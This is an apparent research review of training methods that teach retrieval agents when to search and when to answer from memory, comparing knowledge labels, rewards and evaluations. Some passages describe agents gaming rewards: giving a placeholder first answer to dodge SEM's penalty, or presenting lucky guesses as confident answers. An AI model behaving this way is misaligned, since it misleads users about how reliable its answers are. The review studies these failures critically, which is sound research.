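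The ablation compares average failure rates for the 3B model on five benchmarks:

| Version | Failure rate, % |
|---|---|
| Full KbSD | 46.5 |
| Forward distillation only | 49.1 |
| Reverse distillation only | 64.3 |
| No distillation | 61.9 |

Forward distillation provides most of the gain, and choosing the loss by case adds only 2.6 points. Reverse distillation alone does slightly worse than no distillation. This makes sense if the student rarely refuses at first, because reverse distillation can only adjust responses the student already writes, while forward distillation gives it new ones.

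The "no distillation" scores are identical to KbPO's published scores on all five benchmarks. But KbSD also adds the penalty for needless refusals, which should still apply when only distillation is removed. Feng and colleagues probably reused the old results, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of distillation and the penalty.

KbSD doesn't teach the agent to skip searches either. In one example, the question itself describes HMAS *Platypus* as a Royal Australian Navy ship and asks which organization the submarine HMAS *AE1* belonged to. The agent searched ten times before answering with the navy, although the stated limit is two rounds of searching. The target was to trust memory because the search results scored 0.496, just below the 0.5 threshold for combining both sources. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still relies too much on retrieval.

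### Training with misleading search results

*SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly what happens when search fails. Its agent also answers each of its search queries from memory, without seeing its earlier reasoning. It then gets both the retrieved passages and its own answer, declares which source it is using, and earns a bonus if its final answer matches that source. Unlike KbPO, SOAR doesn't label either source as good or bad in advance, so the agent has to learn which one to trust from whether its final answers are right.

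Huang and colleagues replaced the correct passages with misleading ones for 5% of the training questions, all of which the model could answer from memory. On the usual seven benchmarks, the 7B agents' average exact match fell from 41.5% to 37.6% with Search-R1 and from 40.2% to 36.4% with IKEA, but only from 44.8% to 42.9% with SOAR. The Search-R1 and IKEA agents seem to have overgeneralized from a few bad searches and relied on memory for questions where search would have helped.

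The team also used a language model to judge how often an agent's reasoning had no basis in the information it was given. With the 3B model, this happened in 16.1% of Search-R1's responses and 4.1% of SOAR's. The comparison may favor SOAR because its agent is given its own answers from memory. A remembered fact can therefore count as grounded for SOAR but fabricated for Search-R1, even if it is correct. SOAR's searches also rose during training to about 1.6 per question, so it too learned to choose between sources after searching rather than to search less.

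## How the methods decide that a model knows an answer

The methods differ a lot in how they define what a model knows. KbPO requires three correct answers from memory in five attempts, while AKBE requires only one in eight. A question that the model answers correctly only some of the time can therefore count as known in AKBE but unknown in KbPO, in which case AKBE teaches the agent to answer it from memory and KbPO teaches it to search.

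*SEM* (Sha, Cui and Wang, 2025) has the model write a first answer before it can search, and treats the question as known if that single answer is close enough to the reference answer.

| Method | What counts as known | Attempts | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEM | the first answer is close enough to the reference | 1 | in every rollout |
| IKEA | at least one right answer | several | before training |
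| AKBE | at least one right answer | 8 | during training |
| SAAS | at least two right answers | 4 | during training |
| AdaSearch | at least half the answers right | several | between its two stages |
| KbPO | at least 60% of the answers right | 5 | before training |
| R1-Searcher++ | no label; the correct rollout with the fewest searches sets the standard | 16, with search on | during training |
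| β-GRPO | no label; every token in the search queries needs a probability above 0.4 | 1 | in every rollout |
| Reliability supervision | no label; the model's uncertainty gives an estimate of its accuracy | several | during training |

R1-Searcher++ does not label questions as known or unknown, but it works much like the "at least one" rules. If one of 16 rollouts skips search and happens to be right, zero searches becomes the standard for that question. If each rollout has a 5% chance of doing this, at least one of the 16 will do it 56% of the time.

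### How often a half-known answer passes

Let m be the chance that an attempt from memory is right, and suppose the attempts are independent. The chance that at least k out of n attempts are right is

P(known) = Σ C(n, j) × mʲ × (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j attempts out of n. For "at least one", this simplifies to 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. If memory is right 10% of the time, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.9⁸ = 0.43, so AKBE's rule labels the question known with probability 0.57.

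The table also gives this probability for other rules. No method here uses a threshold of two or five out of eight, but those columns show how changing only the threshold affects the probability.

| Memory is right | 1 of 1 (SEM) | 1 of 8 (AKBE) | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 4 (SAAS) | 3 of 5 (KbPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
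| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The lax rules are least reliable when a training set contains many obscure questions. Suppose a model answering from memory is right 10% of the time on 700 obscure questions and 90% of the time on 300 familiar ones. AKBE's rule labels all 300 familiar questions known, along with about 399 of the obscure ones. The model's answers from memory to these "known" questions are then right only 44% of the time. Under SAAS's rule the figure is 81%, and under KbPO's it is 88%.

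Strict rules can make the opposite mistake, labeling a question unknown when the model can usually answer it. If the model answers a question correctly from memory 70% of the time, KbPO's rule labels it unknown 16% of the time. But this mistake usually leads to an extra search rather than a wrong answer, so most users would probably prefer it.

SEM's single attempt is a noisy but unbiased test of whether the model knows an answer. If the model answers a question correctly from memory 10% of the time, the question counts as known in 10% of attempts over many rollouts, so the noise averages out. A rule that requires at least one correct answer in eight attempts counts the same question as known 57% of the time, and more training doesn't remove this bias.

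Like AdaSearch's label, the AKBE and SAAS rules for "known" do not account for how much a search would help. Neither method calculates this gain, s − m in the earlier decision rule, although both run attempts with and without search and could estimate it by subtracting one success rate from the other.

### How accurate memory is on "easy" questions

IKEA's results give some idea of how lax its label is. In *Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent*, Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had untrained Qwen2.5 models answer the easy and hard test questions from memory. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

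| Benchmark | 3B: easy | 3B: hard | 7B: easy | 7B: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 36.3 | 3.9 | 41.4 | 4.3 |
| PopQA | 56.1 | 2.5 | 61.1 | 2.3 |
| HotpotQA | 50.4 | 1.6 | 54.7 | 4.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 51.0 | 11.7 | 52.0 | 10.9 |

The 3B model correctly answered only about half of the questions that were labeled easy based on its own attempts. This figure may understate what the model knows, because the labeling prompt included three worked examples, while in the accuracy test the model was only told to answer from memory. The 7B results are a weaker test of the rule, because their labels also came from the 3B model's attempts.

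A reasonable defense of a lax label is that a single right answer in several attempts may show that the fact is in the model's weights, even if the model can't recall it reliably. Reinforcement learning without a search engine raised the 3B model's accuracy on easy questions from 48% to 61%, but on hard questions only from 5% to 7%. So the label does identify questions on which recall can improve. But even after that training, an agent that skipped search on every easy question would get 39% of them wrong.

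In the SAAS threshold test described earlier, accuracy was highest when the threshold was two right answers out of four, though that may be chance. Tang and colleagues report that the agent averaged 1.05 searches with a threshold of one and 1.13 with a threshold of two. This fits the idea that a threshold of one is too lax and makes the agent search too little.

The lower accuracy at stricter thresholds is harder to explain. Tang and colleagues attribute it to "finer grouping" that makes the labels noisier. They seem to treat the threshold as a number of groups, but their formula defines it as a number of right answers.

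AdaSearch offers better evidence, since stricter labels made its agent answer correctly more often when it skipped search. The gain was about 11 points, much smaller than simple arithmetic would predict, because the agent still has to recognize which questions would meet the stricter standard.

### SEM: telling datasets apart

Sha and colleagues built SEM's training set from two sources. They expected the model to know the answers in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and not to know those in MuSiQue, the hard multi-hop benchmark. For each rollout, the reward depends on the first answer:

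F1 of the first answer, if it reaches a threshold τ and the agent does not search

F1 of the final answer, if the first answer is below τ and the agent searches

0 otherwise

An agent that answers correctly and then searches to check therefore loses the entire reward, even if its final answer is also right. Suppose searching always gives the right answer, and the agent's first answer is right 60% of the time. The agent earns an average of 0.6 if it stops after its first answer, but only 0.4 if it searches.

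An agent could avoid the penalty by giving a useless first answer, such as "unknown", and then searching. It would earn the full reward whenever the search worked, and its first answer would not show what the model remembers.

The 7B agent searched on 97.4% of MuSiQue questions and 1.8% of MMLU questions. It also searched on 97.5% of questions from HotpotQA, which was not in its training set. Sha and colleagues count more searching on HotpotQA as better because they treat its questions as unknown to the model.

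But the model knows quite a few of those answers. Tang and colleagues found that an untrained model of the same type and size answered 28.3% of HotpotQA questions correctly from memory. If the SEM agent knew about as many answers, it must have searched on at least nine out of ten of the questions it could have answered from memory. On MMLU it scored 70.9%, so it answered at least 27% of the questions there wrongly without searching.

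The agent may have learned to search on open-ended factual questions and to answer exam questions directly. This habit is sensible, since a search engine may be little help with an exam problem, but it doesn't require the agent to know which answers it remembers. The habit also transferred imperfectly to GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The 7B agent searched on 14.6% of them and scored 71.8%, while a ReSearch agent that never searched scored 82.6%.

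### Right answers that may not be knowledge

All the sampling rules count a model as knowing an answer if it answers correctly often enough. This works well for questions like "What is the capital of France?" but fails in several common cases.

Some questions have only two possible answers, such as which of two films came out first. A model that guesses at random on such a question passes KbPO's rule half the time, SAAS's 69% of the time, and AKBE's almost every time. If a rule required four right answers out of four, the model would pass 6% of the time.

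But a model that doesn't know the answer may not pick at random. If it always picks the film named first, it will answer about half of such questions correctly on every attempt, and no threshold will detect this. Swapping the order of the films or asking for each release date separately would reveal the problem.

A model can also be right every time for the wrong reason. The R1-Searcher++ agent that misdated Miller v. California to 1968 still chose the correct case. If it makes the same mistake on every attempt, the question passes even the strictest rule. The model knows which of the two cases came first in the sense that it reliably gives the right answer, but it would get the year wrong if asked, and would wrongly place Miller before a case from 1970.

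Feng and colleagues call this "spurious correctness" and list it among the problems KbPO should solve, but their measure of certainty compares only final answers with the reference. The risk is greater in AKBE because Chen and colleagues train the model to reproduce the whole text of a correct answer from memory, including any false steps. Checking each intermediate fact would be safer but would also require reference answers for those facts.

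Whether a model answers correctly can also depend on how the question is worded. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) lists "prompt-sensitive" knowledge separately from knowledge that doesn't depend on the prompt. If a model answers one wording of a question correctly 90% of the time and another wording 20% of the time, KbPO's rule labels the first wording known with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.06, although both ask for the same fact. Repeated sampling can't detect this because every attempt uses the same wording.

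The instructions around the question can have a similar effect. The 3B model in the IKEA experiments got up to 11.7% of the "hard" questions right under the second prompt, although it had failed every attempt under the first. Some of this is surely chance, since a model with a 10% chance of answering correctly will fail eight attempts in a row 43% of the time.

This problem is more direct in AKBE, because its search-off prompt differs from the prompt the agent later sees when it decides whether to search. AdaSearch's separate memory prompt avoids the mismatch. In SEM, the agent gives its first answer in the same rollout in which it decides whether to search, so the conditions match there too.

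### Questions with one unknown step

On a multi-hop question, a single label covers several facts. A model that recalls each fact 80% of the time, independently of the others, will recall all the facts for a two-step question 64% of the time and for a five-step question 33% of the time. KbPO's rule would usually label the two-step question known and the five-step question unknown, although the model knows each fact equally well.

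Suppose that, for the earlier question about who was US president when Citibank was founded, the model recalls the year 5% of the time and the president for a given year 95% of the time. It answers the question correctly about 5% of the time, but AKBE's rule still labels the question known with probability 0.32. The best behavior is to search for the year and recall the president, so neither "known" nor "unknown" is an accurate label.

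Huang and colleagues acknowledge this when they say an ideal agent should split a question into parts and judge whether it knows each one, but IKEA's label applies to the whole question. The methods that count searches handle this case better. When none of the model's attempts from memory is right, AKBE trains it to imitate the correct rollout with the fewest searches, which for the Citibank question would probably be one that looks up only the year. R1-Searcher++ similarly favors the rollout with the fewest searches. Reliability supervision fits the problem best because it estimates the model's accuracy at each step.

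### Facts that have changed

A reference answer can also go out of date. Suppose a question written in 2018 asks who the British monarch is, with Elizabeth II as the reference. Charles III succeeded her in 2022, and a model trained on text from 2024 may well give his name. All of its attempts then count as wrong, so every sampling rule labels the question unknown. If the agent searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, it finds Elizabeth II and earns the full reward. A model that still answers Elizabeth II from memory is labeled as knowing the answer.

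This could happen in IKEA, SAAS and KbPO because they all search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. R1-Searcher++ uses a 2019 copy and trains the model to memorize what it retrieves, so an old page could also replace a newer, correct memory. Probably few questions are affected, since most benchmark questions ask about settled facts such as birthplaces and release dates.

The bigger problem comes after training, when facts change. Suppose that during training the model, the reference answer and the copy of Wikipedia all have the same person holding some office. Searching never improves the answer, so the agent learns not to search. When someone else takes the office, the model's memory doesn't change, and the agent keeps giving the old name with the same confidence. To prevent this, a label would have to reflect how quickly a fact is likely to change as well as whether the model remembers it.

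KbPO's overview diagram places changing information in the unknown group, but its formula only checks agreement with the reference. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws the distinction more clearly for image generators. A generator can learn the fixed geometry of a flag during training, but some knowledge changes faster than anyone retrains the model, so the system has to look it up each time.

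Some commercial models already search for recent facts quite reliably. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 400 multiple-choice questions, some about widely known facts and others about news they believed was newer than the models' training data. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on more than 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions and often declined to answer instead.

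Pathirage and Srijomkwan caution that these scores measure how particular products trigger searches, not metacognition (awareness of one's own knowledge) in a strict sense. News questions may be easier than the monarch question, because the model has no stored answer or the wording suggests a recent event. The monarch question's wording stays the same when the answer changes, and the model has an old answer stored.

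### Inferring the label from the question

Every sampling rule needs a reference answer, which an agent doesn't have after training. Feng and colleagues list this as a limitation of KbPO. The agent could sample several answers and see whether they agree, but that takes time and misses errors that the model makes consistently. In practice, the agent has to predict from the question and its own internal state whether its answers from memory would have passed the test.

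The question alone is a fairly good guide to whether a model knows the answer. In the table of IKEA results, the easy and hard labels made with the 3B model fit the 7B model almost as well as they fit the 3B model itself. The 7B model answered 52% of the easy questions and 5% of the hard ones. The labels therefore seem to reflect mostly how well known a fact is, at least for two models from the same family. An agent could do fairly well by searching only for obscure facts, but it would fail to search when it has a famous fact wrong, and would search needlessly for obscure facts it remembers.

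Some evidence suggests that an agent's learned sense of when to search carries over to new kinds of questions. IKEA's 7B instruct agent trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, where it averaged 0.30 and 0.60 more searches, respectively, on hard questions than on easy ones. The differences were 0.53 on PopQA and 0.45 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which it had not trained on. The agent distinguished easy from hard questions about as well on the new datasets, but these results don't show whether it relied on its own memory or on how obscure the questions looked.

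A model's uncertainty can also indicate whether it knows an answer. Huang and colleagues tested FLARE, an older method that searches when the model's next sentence contains a low-probability token. With the untrained 3B model, FLARE averaged 0.15 searches on easy questions and 0.47 on hard ones, and its accuracy was about the same as without search. Huang and colleagues conclude that token probability is a poor trigger for searching, though it did separate easy questions from hard ones to some extent. FLARE searched too rarely, and its searches hardly helped.

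Wang and Lu define the boundary without reference answers, using the entropy of the model's response, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible words. On three collections of answerable and unanswerable questions, this method classified 67% to 70% correctly, averaged over the two groups, and beat the best alternative by roughly 4 to 8 points. But an unanswerable question is different from one that has an answer this model doesn't know. The entropy thresholds of 40 and 170 are far too high for a single word, so the method presumably sums entropy over the whole response, which would make long answers look uncertain.

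A newer approach reads from the model's internal representations whether it needs to search. *Search-G1* (2026) calibrates two such readouts with interventions and regularly refits them as the model changes during training. Its reward still prioritizes correct answers, but it needs no external judge to decide whether a search was necessary. This seems a promising way to use information that isn't in the question's wording.

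An agent will meet many names that it never saw in training. In the image requests that Wang and colleagues studied, 93.1% of 31,537 entities appeared in only one request. An agent can't learn a separate label for each name, so it has to learn signs of knowledge that also apply to new names.

The proportion of skipped searches that are justified also depends on how many of the questions the agent knows. Suppose an agent skips search on 80% of the questions it knows and 20% of those it doesn't. If it knows half of the questions, as in a balanced training set, 80% of its skips are justified. If it knows only a quarter of the questions users ask, that falls to 57%, even though it recognizes each kind of question as well as before.

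## Whether these rewards teach calibration or confident guessing

An agent that skips a search because it remembers the fact looks the same from outside as one that skips it and guesses. The rewards for right and wrong answers, with and without a search, partly determine which habit the agent learns.

### What each outcome earns

The table gives the reward for a well-formatted answer after no search or one search. The last row comes from *MASH* (Gul, Cardie and Goyal, 2025), which has an unusually harsh search penalty. It reduces the reward for a right answer that took more searches than the correct rollout with the fewest searches in its group. The paper tests three penalties, and the table shows the strictest.

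| Method | Right, no search | Right, one search | Wrong, no search | Wrong, one search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R1-Searcher++ | 1, plus a bonus if other rollouts searched | 1, plus a bonus only if no correct rollout searched less | 0 | 0 |
| IKEA | 1.60 | 1.40 | 0 | 0.05 |
| SAAS | 1 | 0.95 to 1 | partial credit for shared words | the same partial credit |
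| MASH (strictest) | 1 | 0 if another rollout was right without searching, otherwise 1 | 0 | 0 |

All four boundary rewards can score a right answer from memory above a right answer after a search. Only IKEA scores a wrong answer higher if the agent searched first, and the difference is just 0.05. Under IKEA, a right guess from memory earns 1.60 more than a wrong one, so even when searching is sure to fail, guessing earns more on average if the guess has more than about a 3% chance of being right.

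Under these rewards, an agent that doesn't know an answer has a reason to search only if the search might find it. Failing to check carries almost no penalty in itself.

### Do lucky guesses average out?

Within a single rollout, Tang and colleagues' reward shares a flaw they attribute to fixed search penalties, which they say "cannot distinguish disciplined restraint from lazy guessing". A correct answer from memory earns 1 whether the model gives that answer 95% of the time or 10% of the time. When a guess is right, training makes both the guess and the reasoning that led to it more likely.

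The natural reply is that luck averages out over many attempts. Suppose that on some question, answering from memory is right 10% of the time, searching is right 70% of the time, and half the rollouts use each method. With a plain outcome reward, the mean is 0.4. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a lucky guess gets an advantage of +0.6 and a wrong guess gets −0.4. On average, ten guesses include one lucky one, so their advantages add up to −3.0, while those of ten searches add up to +3.0. Training reinforces the lucky guess when it occurs but discourages guessing overall.

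This reply is sound as long as searching works better than guessing. If searching is right only 5% of the time on that question, the mean reward is 0.075, and the rewards for ten guesses, measured against that mean, add up to +0.25. Training then favors a guess that is wrong nine times in ten. Guessing is the best choice for an agent that must answer, but rewarding it also trains the agent to present guesses as answers.

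Averaging also fails if one lucky guess can change the reward for other attempts in the group. Under MASH's strictest penalty, one right answer from memory cancels the reward for every right answer that used a search. Say five of 16 rollouts skip search, about the proportion at the start of MASH's reinforcement learning. If answers from memory are right 10% of the time, at least one of the five will be right in 41% of groups. If answers that use search are right 70% of the time, answering from memory earns a higher average reward once it is right more than about 21% of the time. Under a plain outcome reward, it would have to be right more than 70% of the time. The bonus in R1-Searcher++ has the same weakness.

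Even a fair average may mix questions the model knows with questions it doesn't. A SAAS run goes through its training set once, with a handful of rollouts per question, so most of the averaging happens across questions that look alike to the model. Suppose the model always knows half the questions of some kind, never knows the other half, and can't tell them apart. Answering without searching is then right 50% of the time overall. If searching is right 40% of the time on both halves, training favors skipping the search on all of them, and the agent will get the half it doesn't know wrong every time.

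One possible remedy is to penalize wrong answers. Gul and colleagues tried this with a model that had no search engine, giving +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. On all three datasets, the model learned within 25 training steps to decline every question. With these rewards, answering earns more than declining on average only if the model is right more than half the time. A model that is right on a quarter of questions would average −0.5 by answering them all, so it can easily improve its reward by learning to decline everything. Gul and colleagues also scored answers by exact match, which marks some right answers wrong and so lowers the average reward for answering further. A penalty might work better for agents that can search instead of declining, but its size would need to be chosen carefully.

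### Why fewer searches are not evidence of self-knowledge

In this example, a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions. Its memory is always right on those 40 and never right on the other 60. Searching gives the right answer 70% of the time on any question. The table compares four agents.

| Agent | Searches | Right from memory | Right after searching | Total right | Unsearched answers that are right |
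|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always searches | 100 | 0 | 70 | 70 | none given |
| Skips 50 searches at random | 50 | 20 | 35 | 55 | 40% |
| Skips on 35 known and 15 unknown questions | 50 | 35 | 35 | 70 | 70% |
| Skips on exactly the 40 known questions | 60 | 40 | 42 | 82 | 100% |

Of the two agents that search 50 times, one gets 15 more questions right. The agent with perfect self-knowledge searches more than either. A lower search count could therefore mean that an agent is better at judging when to search, or only that it skips more searches.

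Comparing accuracy as well as search counts helps only if the agents are equally good at searching. If searching always worked for the agent that skips searches at random, it would get 20 answers right from memory and 50 from searching. Its 70 right answers with 50 searches would match the selective agent's result. Training changes both when an agent searches and how well it writes queries and reads results, so a better score with fewer searches can come entirely from better searching.

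The selective agent would also look excellent in a typical results table, because it matches the accuracy of constant searching with half as many searches. But 15 of its 50 unsearched answers are wrong, and users can't tell which ones from the answers themselves.

### Searching less, searching selectively and being calibrated

These examples involve three separate achievements. An agent can search less, which we can measure by counting its searches. It can skip the searches that would have added little. Its confidence can also match its accuracy, so that answers it presents as certain are nearly always right.

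Boundary rewards can teach an agent to skip the right searches without making its confidence match its accuracy. Gul and colleagues prove that the best policy under a reward like theirs makes a single comparison. It answers from memory if its expected accuracy there is higher than the best average reward it could get by searching. (The proof treats the search penalty as fixed, whereas in actual training it depends on the other rollouts in the group.)

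If searching gives the right answer 70% of the time, an agent trained with IKEA's reward breaks even between searching and answering from memory when its memory is about 62% likely to be right. An agent with perfect judgment would therefore skip the search both when its memory is right 65% of the time and when it is right 99% of the time. It earns nothing extra for wording the two answers differently. If it meets equal numbers of both kinds of question, 18% of its unsearched answers will be wrong, even though every decision to skip the search was correct.

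Teaching calibrated confidence takes a reward for the confidence itself. For example, the agent could state a probability p that its answer is right and lose (p − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability m, the average loss is

(p − m)² + m(1 − m)

which is smallest when p equals m. None of the rewards in the table above has a term like this.

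An agent can also be calibrated and still choose its searches badly. The random skipper in the example could be perfectly calibrated by reporting 40% confidence in every answer it gives without searching, while still wasting half its searches on questions whose answers it already knows or can't find.

### MASH: does searching follow what the model knows?

MASH offers the best direct evidence on whether a search penalty can teach an agent to skip the right searches. Gul and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 1,000 synthetic examples, each with a random number of searches from zero to two, solely to make the agent try different amounts of searching. A different model wrote the examples, so they contained no information about what the 3B model knew. They then trained the agent using reinforcement learning with the search penalty, separately for each dataset.

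To test the result, they sampled the original model's answers to each test question without search. They then compared how often the trained agent tried to search on questions the original model always got wrong and on those it always got right. The table shows these rates as percentages. The last row shows rates of declining instead of searching, because that model was trained with knowledge labels to decline questions it couldn't answer.

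| Agent | Natural Questions: always wrong | Natural Questions: always right | HotpotQA: always wrong | HotpotQA: always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66.2 | 64.6 | 68.6 | 61.0 |
| MASH (strictest) | 85.4 | 19.3 | 91.2 | 30.9 |
| Trained to decline | 84.5 | 12.9 | 85.9 | 12.4 |

The result on Natural Questions closely resembles the 100-question example. The overall search rate barely changed, from about two-thirds of questions before reinforcement learning to 64% afterward. But the gap in search rates between unknown and known questions grew from under 2 percentage points to 66. The agent learned to search more selectively without any knowledge labels.

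The test compares only the questions that the model always failed (45% of Natural Questions) with those it always answered correctly (11%). It leaves out the other 44%, which the model answers correctly from memory only some of the time, and where deciding whether to search takes the most judgment.

The agent answered 36% of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset without searching, and 57.4% of those answers were right. That is far better than it would have done by skipping searches at random, since a version trained without a search engine got 26% of all questions right. But more than four in ten of the unsearched answers were wrong, so the agent is poorly calibrated if it presents them all as settled.

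Gul and colleagues conclude that the agent can tell which questions it knows, because its answers were about as accurate with searching (55.8%) as without. But the questions it answered without searching were probably easier, so searching might still have improved those answers. A version with a milder penalty searched on nearly every question and scored 59.8% overall, against 56.4% for the strict version. If the two versions did equally well on the questions that the strict one searched, searching would have led to correct answers on about 67% of the questions it skipped. By this rough estimate, skipping the search lowered accuracy on those questions by ten percentage points, and this search engine wouldn't have fixed most of the agent's unsearched errors.

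### The same reward can also teach pure guessing

Without the random-search examples, the strictest penalty made the HotpotQA agent stop searching, and it scored 27.0% instead of 53.3%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the agent also stopped searching, and nearly nine in ten of its answers were wrong. The reward was the same with and without the examples, so whether an agent learns to search selectively or to guess also depends on which behaviors it tries early in training.

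Training failed in the opposite direction when Gul and colleagues replaced the search engine with a helper that always returned the correct answer. Within 50 steps, every agent learned to ask for help on every question, even under the strictest penalty. Answering from memory where possible would have avoided the penalty, but asking for help earned reward so easily that the agents never found this better policy. They needed some searches to fail in order to learn that memory was sometimes the better source.

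A better search engine may not produce a better-calibrated agent, because it could remove the failures from which the agent learns when its memory is enough.

### Other datasets and larger models

MASH's decisions about when to search carried over fairly well to other datasets. After training on HotpotQA, the agent tried to search on 80% of the Natural Questions items that the original model always got wrong and on 28% of those it always got right. This 52-point gap is large, though smaller than the 66-point gap of the agent trained on Natural Questions itself. The gap on TriviaQA was also 52 points. An agent trained with the milder penalty and no random-search examples had gaps of only 7 to 8 points on these datasets, because it tried to search on almost every question.

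Training on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which contains only multi-hop questions, carried over well to HotpotQA but less well to single-hop questions. All of these questions are short and factual, so moving between them is a much smaller change than moving to medicine or law.

Gul and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA. About 61% of the answers it gave without searching were right, compared with 60% for the 3B model. The larger model has more knowledge, but that evidently didn't make it much more selective about when to answer from memory. This fits a reward with one break-even point, since a model with more knowledge can skip more searches at the same level of risk.

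### Replaying an agent's decisions

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of test in *To Search or Not to Search*. They went back to each point in a finished attempt where the agent had searched and told it to answer with what it had instead. If the answer was right, they counted the search as over-search. They call this a causal intervention because everything before the changed decision stays the same. They tested agents trained with Search-R1's method and commercial models with a search tool, none of them trained with a boundary reward.

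The results are another reason to distrust search counts. On Natural Questions, outcome-only training cut a 14-billion-parameter model's searches from 1.71 to 1.02 per question, but its over-search rate, the share of searches that were unnecessary by this test, rose from 19% to 32%. The same thing happened on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

The over-search test allows one attempt, so a lucky guess can make a useful search look unnecessary. This may partly explain why the over-search rate was 74% on HotpotQA's comparison questions, many of which offer two options, but only 32% on questions where one fact leads to the next. The under-search measure is even looser because it counts every wrong final answer, including those that no further search would have corrected. GPT-4o-mini, for example, got 17% of Natural Questions right, so its under-search rate was 83%.

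Zhang and colleagues then asked the agent whether it knew the answer, and separately made it answer without searching:

| Type of search | Share of searches | Agent says it knows | Agent is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-search | 19.0% | 57.5% | 23.6% |
| Useful search | 81.0% | 48.6% | 14.2% |

The agent said it knew the answer about half the time and was right about one time in six. It was overconfident by 34 percentage points in both rows. It claimed to know the answer a little more often where its accuracy was higher, so its claims were slightly informative, but they weren't reliable enough to justify skipping a search. Oddly, the agent was right on only 23.6% of the over-searches, even though an over-search is defined by a right answer. The two tests evidently measure different things, perhaps because the agent can use passages it has already found in the over-search test.

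Their remedy, called DAS, turns these replays into training examples. The agent learns to prefer the version that answered at once when a search was unnecessary, and a version that kept searching when an answer was wrong. The gains were small. The 7B agent's over-search rate on Natural Questions fell from 32.8% to 30.8%, and its under-search rate from 52.1% to 51.8%.

The ablations of DAS deserve little weight. Without the over-search examples, the published over-search rate is exactly 3.00 points above the original agent's, and the running time is exactly 15% longer, for both model sizes on all three datasets. Six separate measurements are very unlikely to agree that closely. The accuracy and error rates in the paper's text also differ from those in its results table for the same 7B agents.

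### Questions that have no answer

A well-calibrated agent should also notice when neither memory nor search can answer a question. Xie and colleagues built a test of this ability with 1,188 questions, half of them answerable. The other half ask about unknowable facts, rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out something essential, such as whether "the capital of Georgia" refers to the country or the US state. The researchers matched the two halves in length and topic so that a model couldn't tell them apart by style.

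Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. It also made models decline fewer of the unanswerable ones, but most of the average drop mentioned earlier comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. For the other eight models, the rate fell only from about 52.7% to 50.2%, so search harmed them much less than the average suggests.

Whether models declined to answer depended far more on what the search returned than on whether they searched. Six models declined only 16% to 20% of the unanswerable questions when all the relevant passages seemed to support an answer, but 89% to 99% when those passages all indicated that the question had no answer. Passages of the second kind made up only 13% to 22% of the results, since people rarely write about questions nobody can answer. A model's confidence after searching therefore depends heavily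 on what people have written about the question.

OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research was the most accurate of three related systems on answerable questions and the least willing to decline unanswerable ones. It used the equivalent of 38,900 tokens per correct response, over 221 times as many as GPT-4o-mini without search. The questions were short, so the result is weak evidence about how such systems behave on long research tasks.

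Telling models in the prompt that they could decline to answer raised the share of unanswerable questions they declined from 50.2% to 60.2%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points, and the cost per correct response fell by about a quarter. Any reward meant to teach models to recognize what they know should have to outperform a prompt like this.

### What a decisive evaluation would report

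A convincing test would start by measuring, for each question, the trained agent's own chance of being right from memory (m) and after searching (s). Evaluators would run every question many times with search switched off and many times with at least one search required. They would then let the agent answer normally and record whether it searches.

The most important result would be the error rate on answers given without searching, along with the number of those answers, because an agent could get a very low error rate by skipping search only on the easiest questions. Evaluators should also report how many of the errors a search would have fixed, since guessing may have been the best option for an agent with a poor search engine.

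Evaluations need to report both over-search and under-search, because an agent can eliminate over-search by never searching. Given m and s, the earlier decision rule identifies both kinds of mistake. Repeated attempts prevent one lucky answer from determining whether a choice is classified as either mistake.

The two kinds of mistake can also go into one number, the value lost on each question:

loss = max(m, s − c) − value of the agent's choice

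The agent's choice is worth m if it skips the search and s − c if it searches, where c is the penalty for searching. In the 100-question example, with c at 0.1, perfect decisions are worth 76 right answers after subtracting the penalty. The selective agent gets 65, constant searching gets 60 and random skipping gets 50. This measure separates the two agents that search equally often, and it doesn't reward an agent for writing better queries, because s comes from the agent itself.

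Evaluators could test whether an agent has learned to judge its own memory or just which topics are obscure by comparing its decisions to search with what a different model can answer from memory. If the other model's memory predicts the agent's searches as well as the agent's own memory does, the agent has probably learned to recognize famous subjects. The most informative questions would be those that only one of the two models can answer from memory.

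New domains should include specialist topics and recent events as well as other trivia sets. Evaluators should report search rates separately for known and unknown questions, because the overall rate depends on how many of each the test contains. For long research tasks, they would need to measure m and s at each step.

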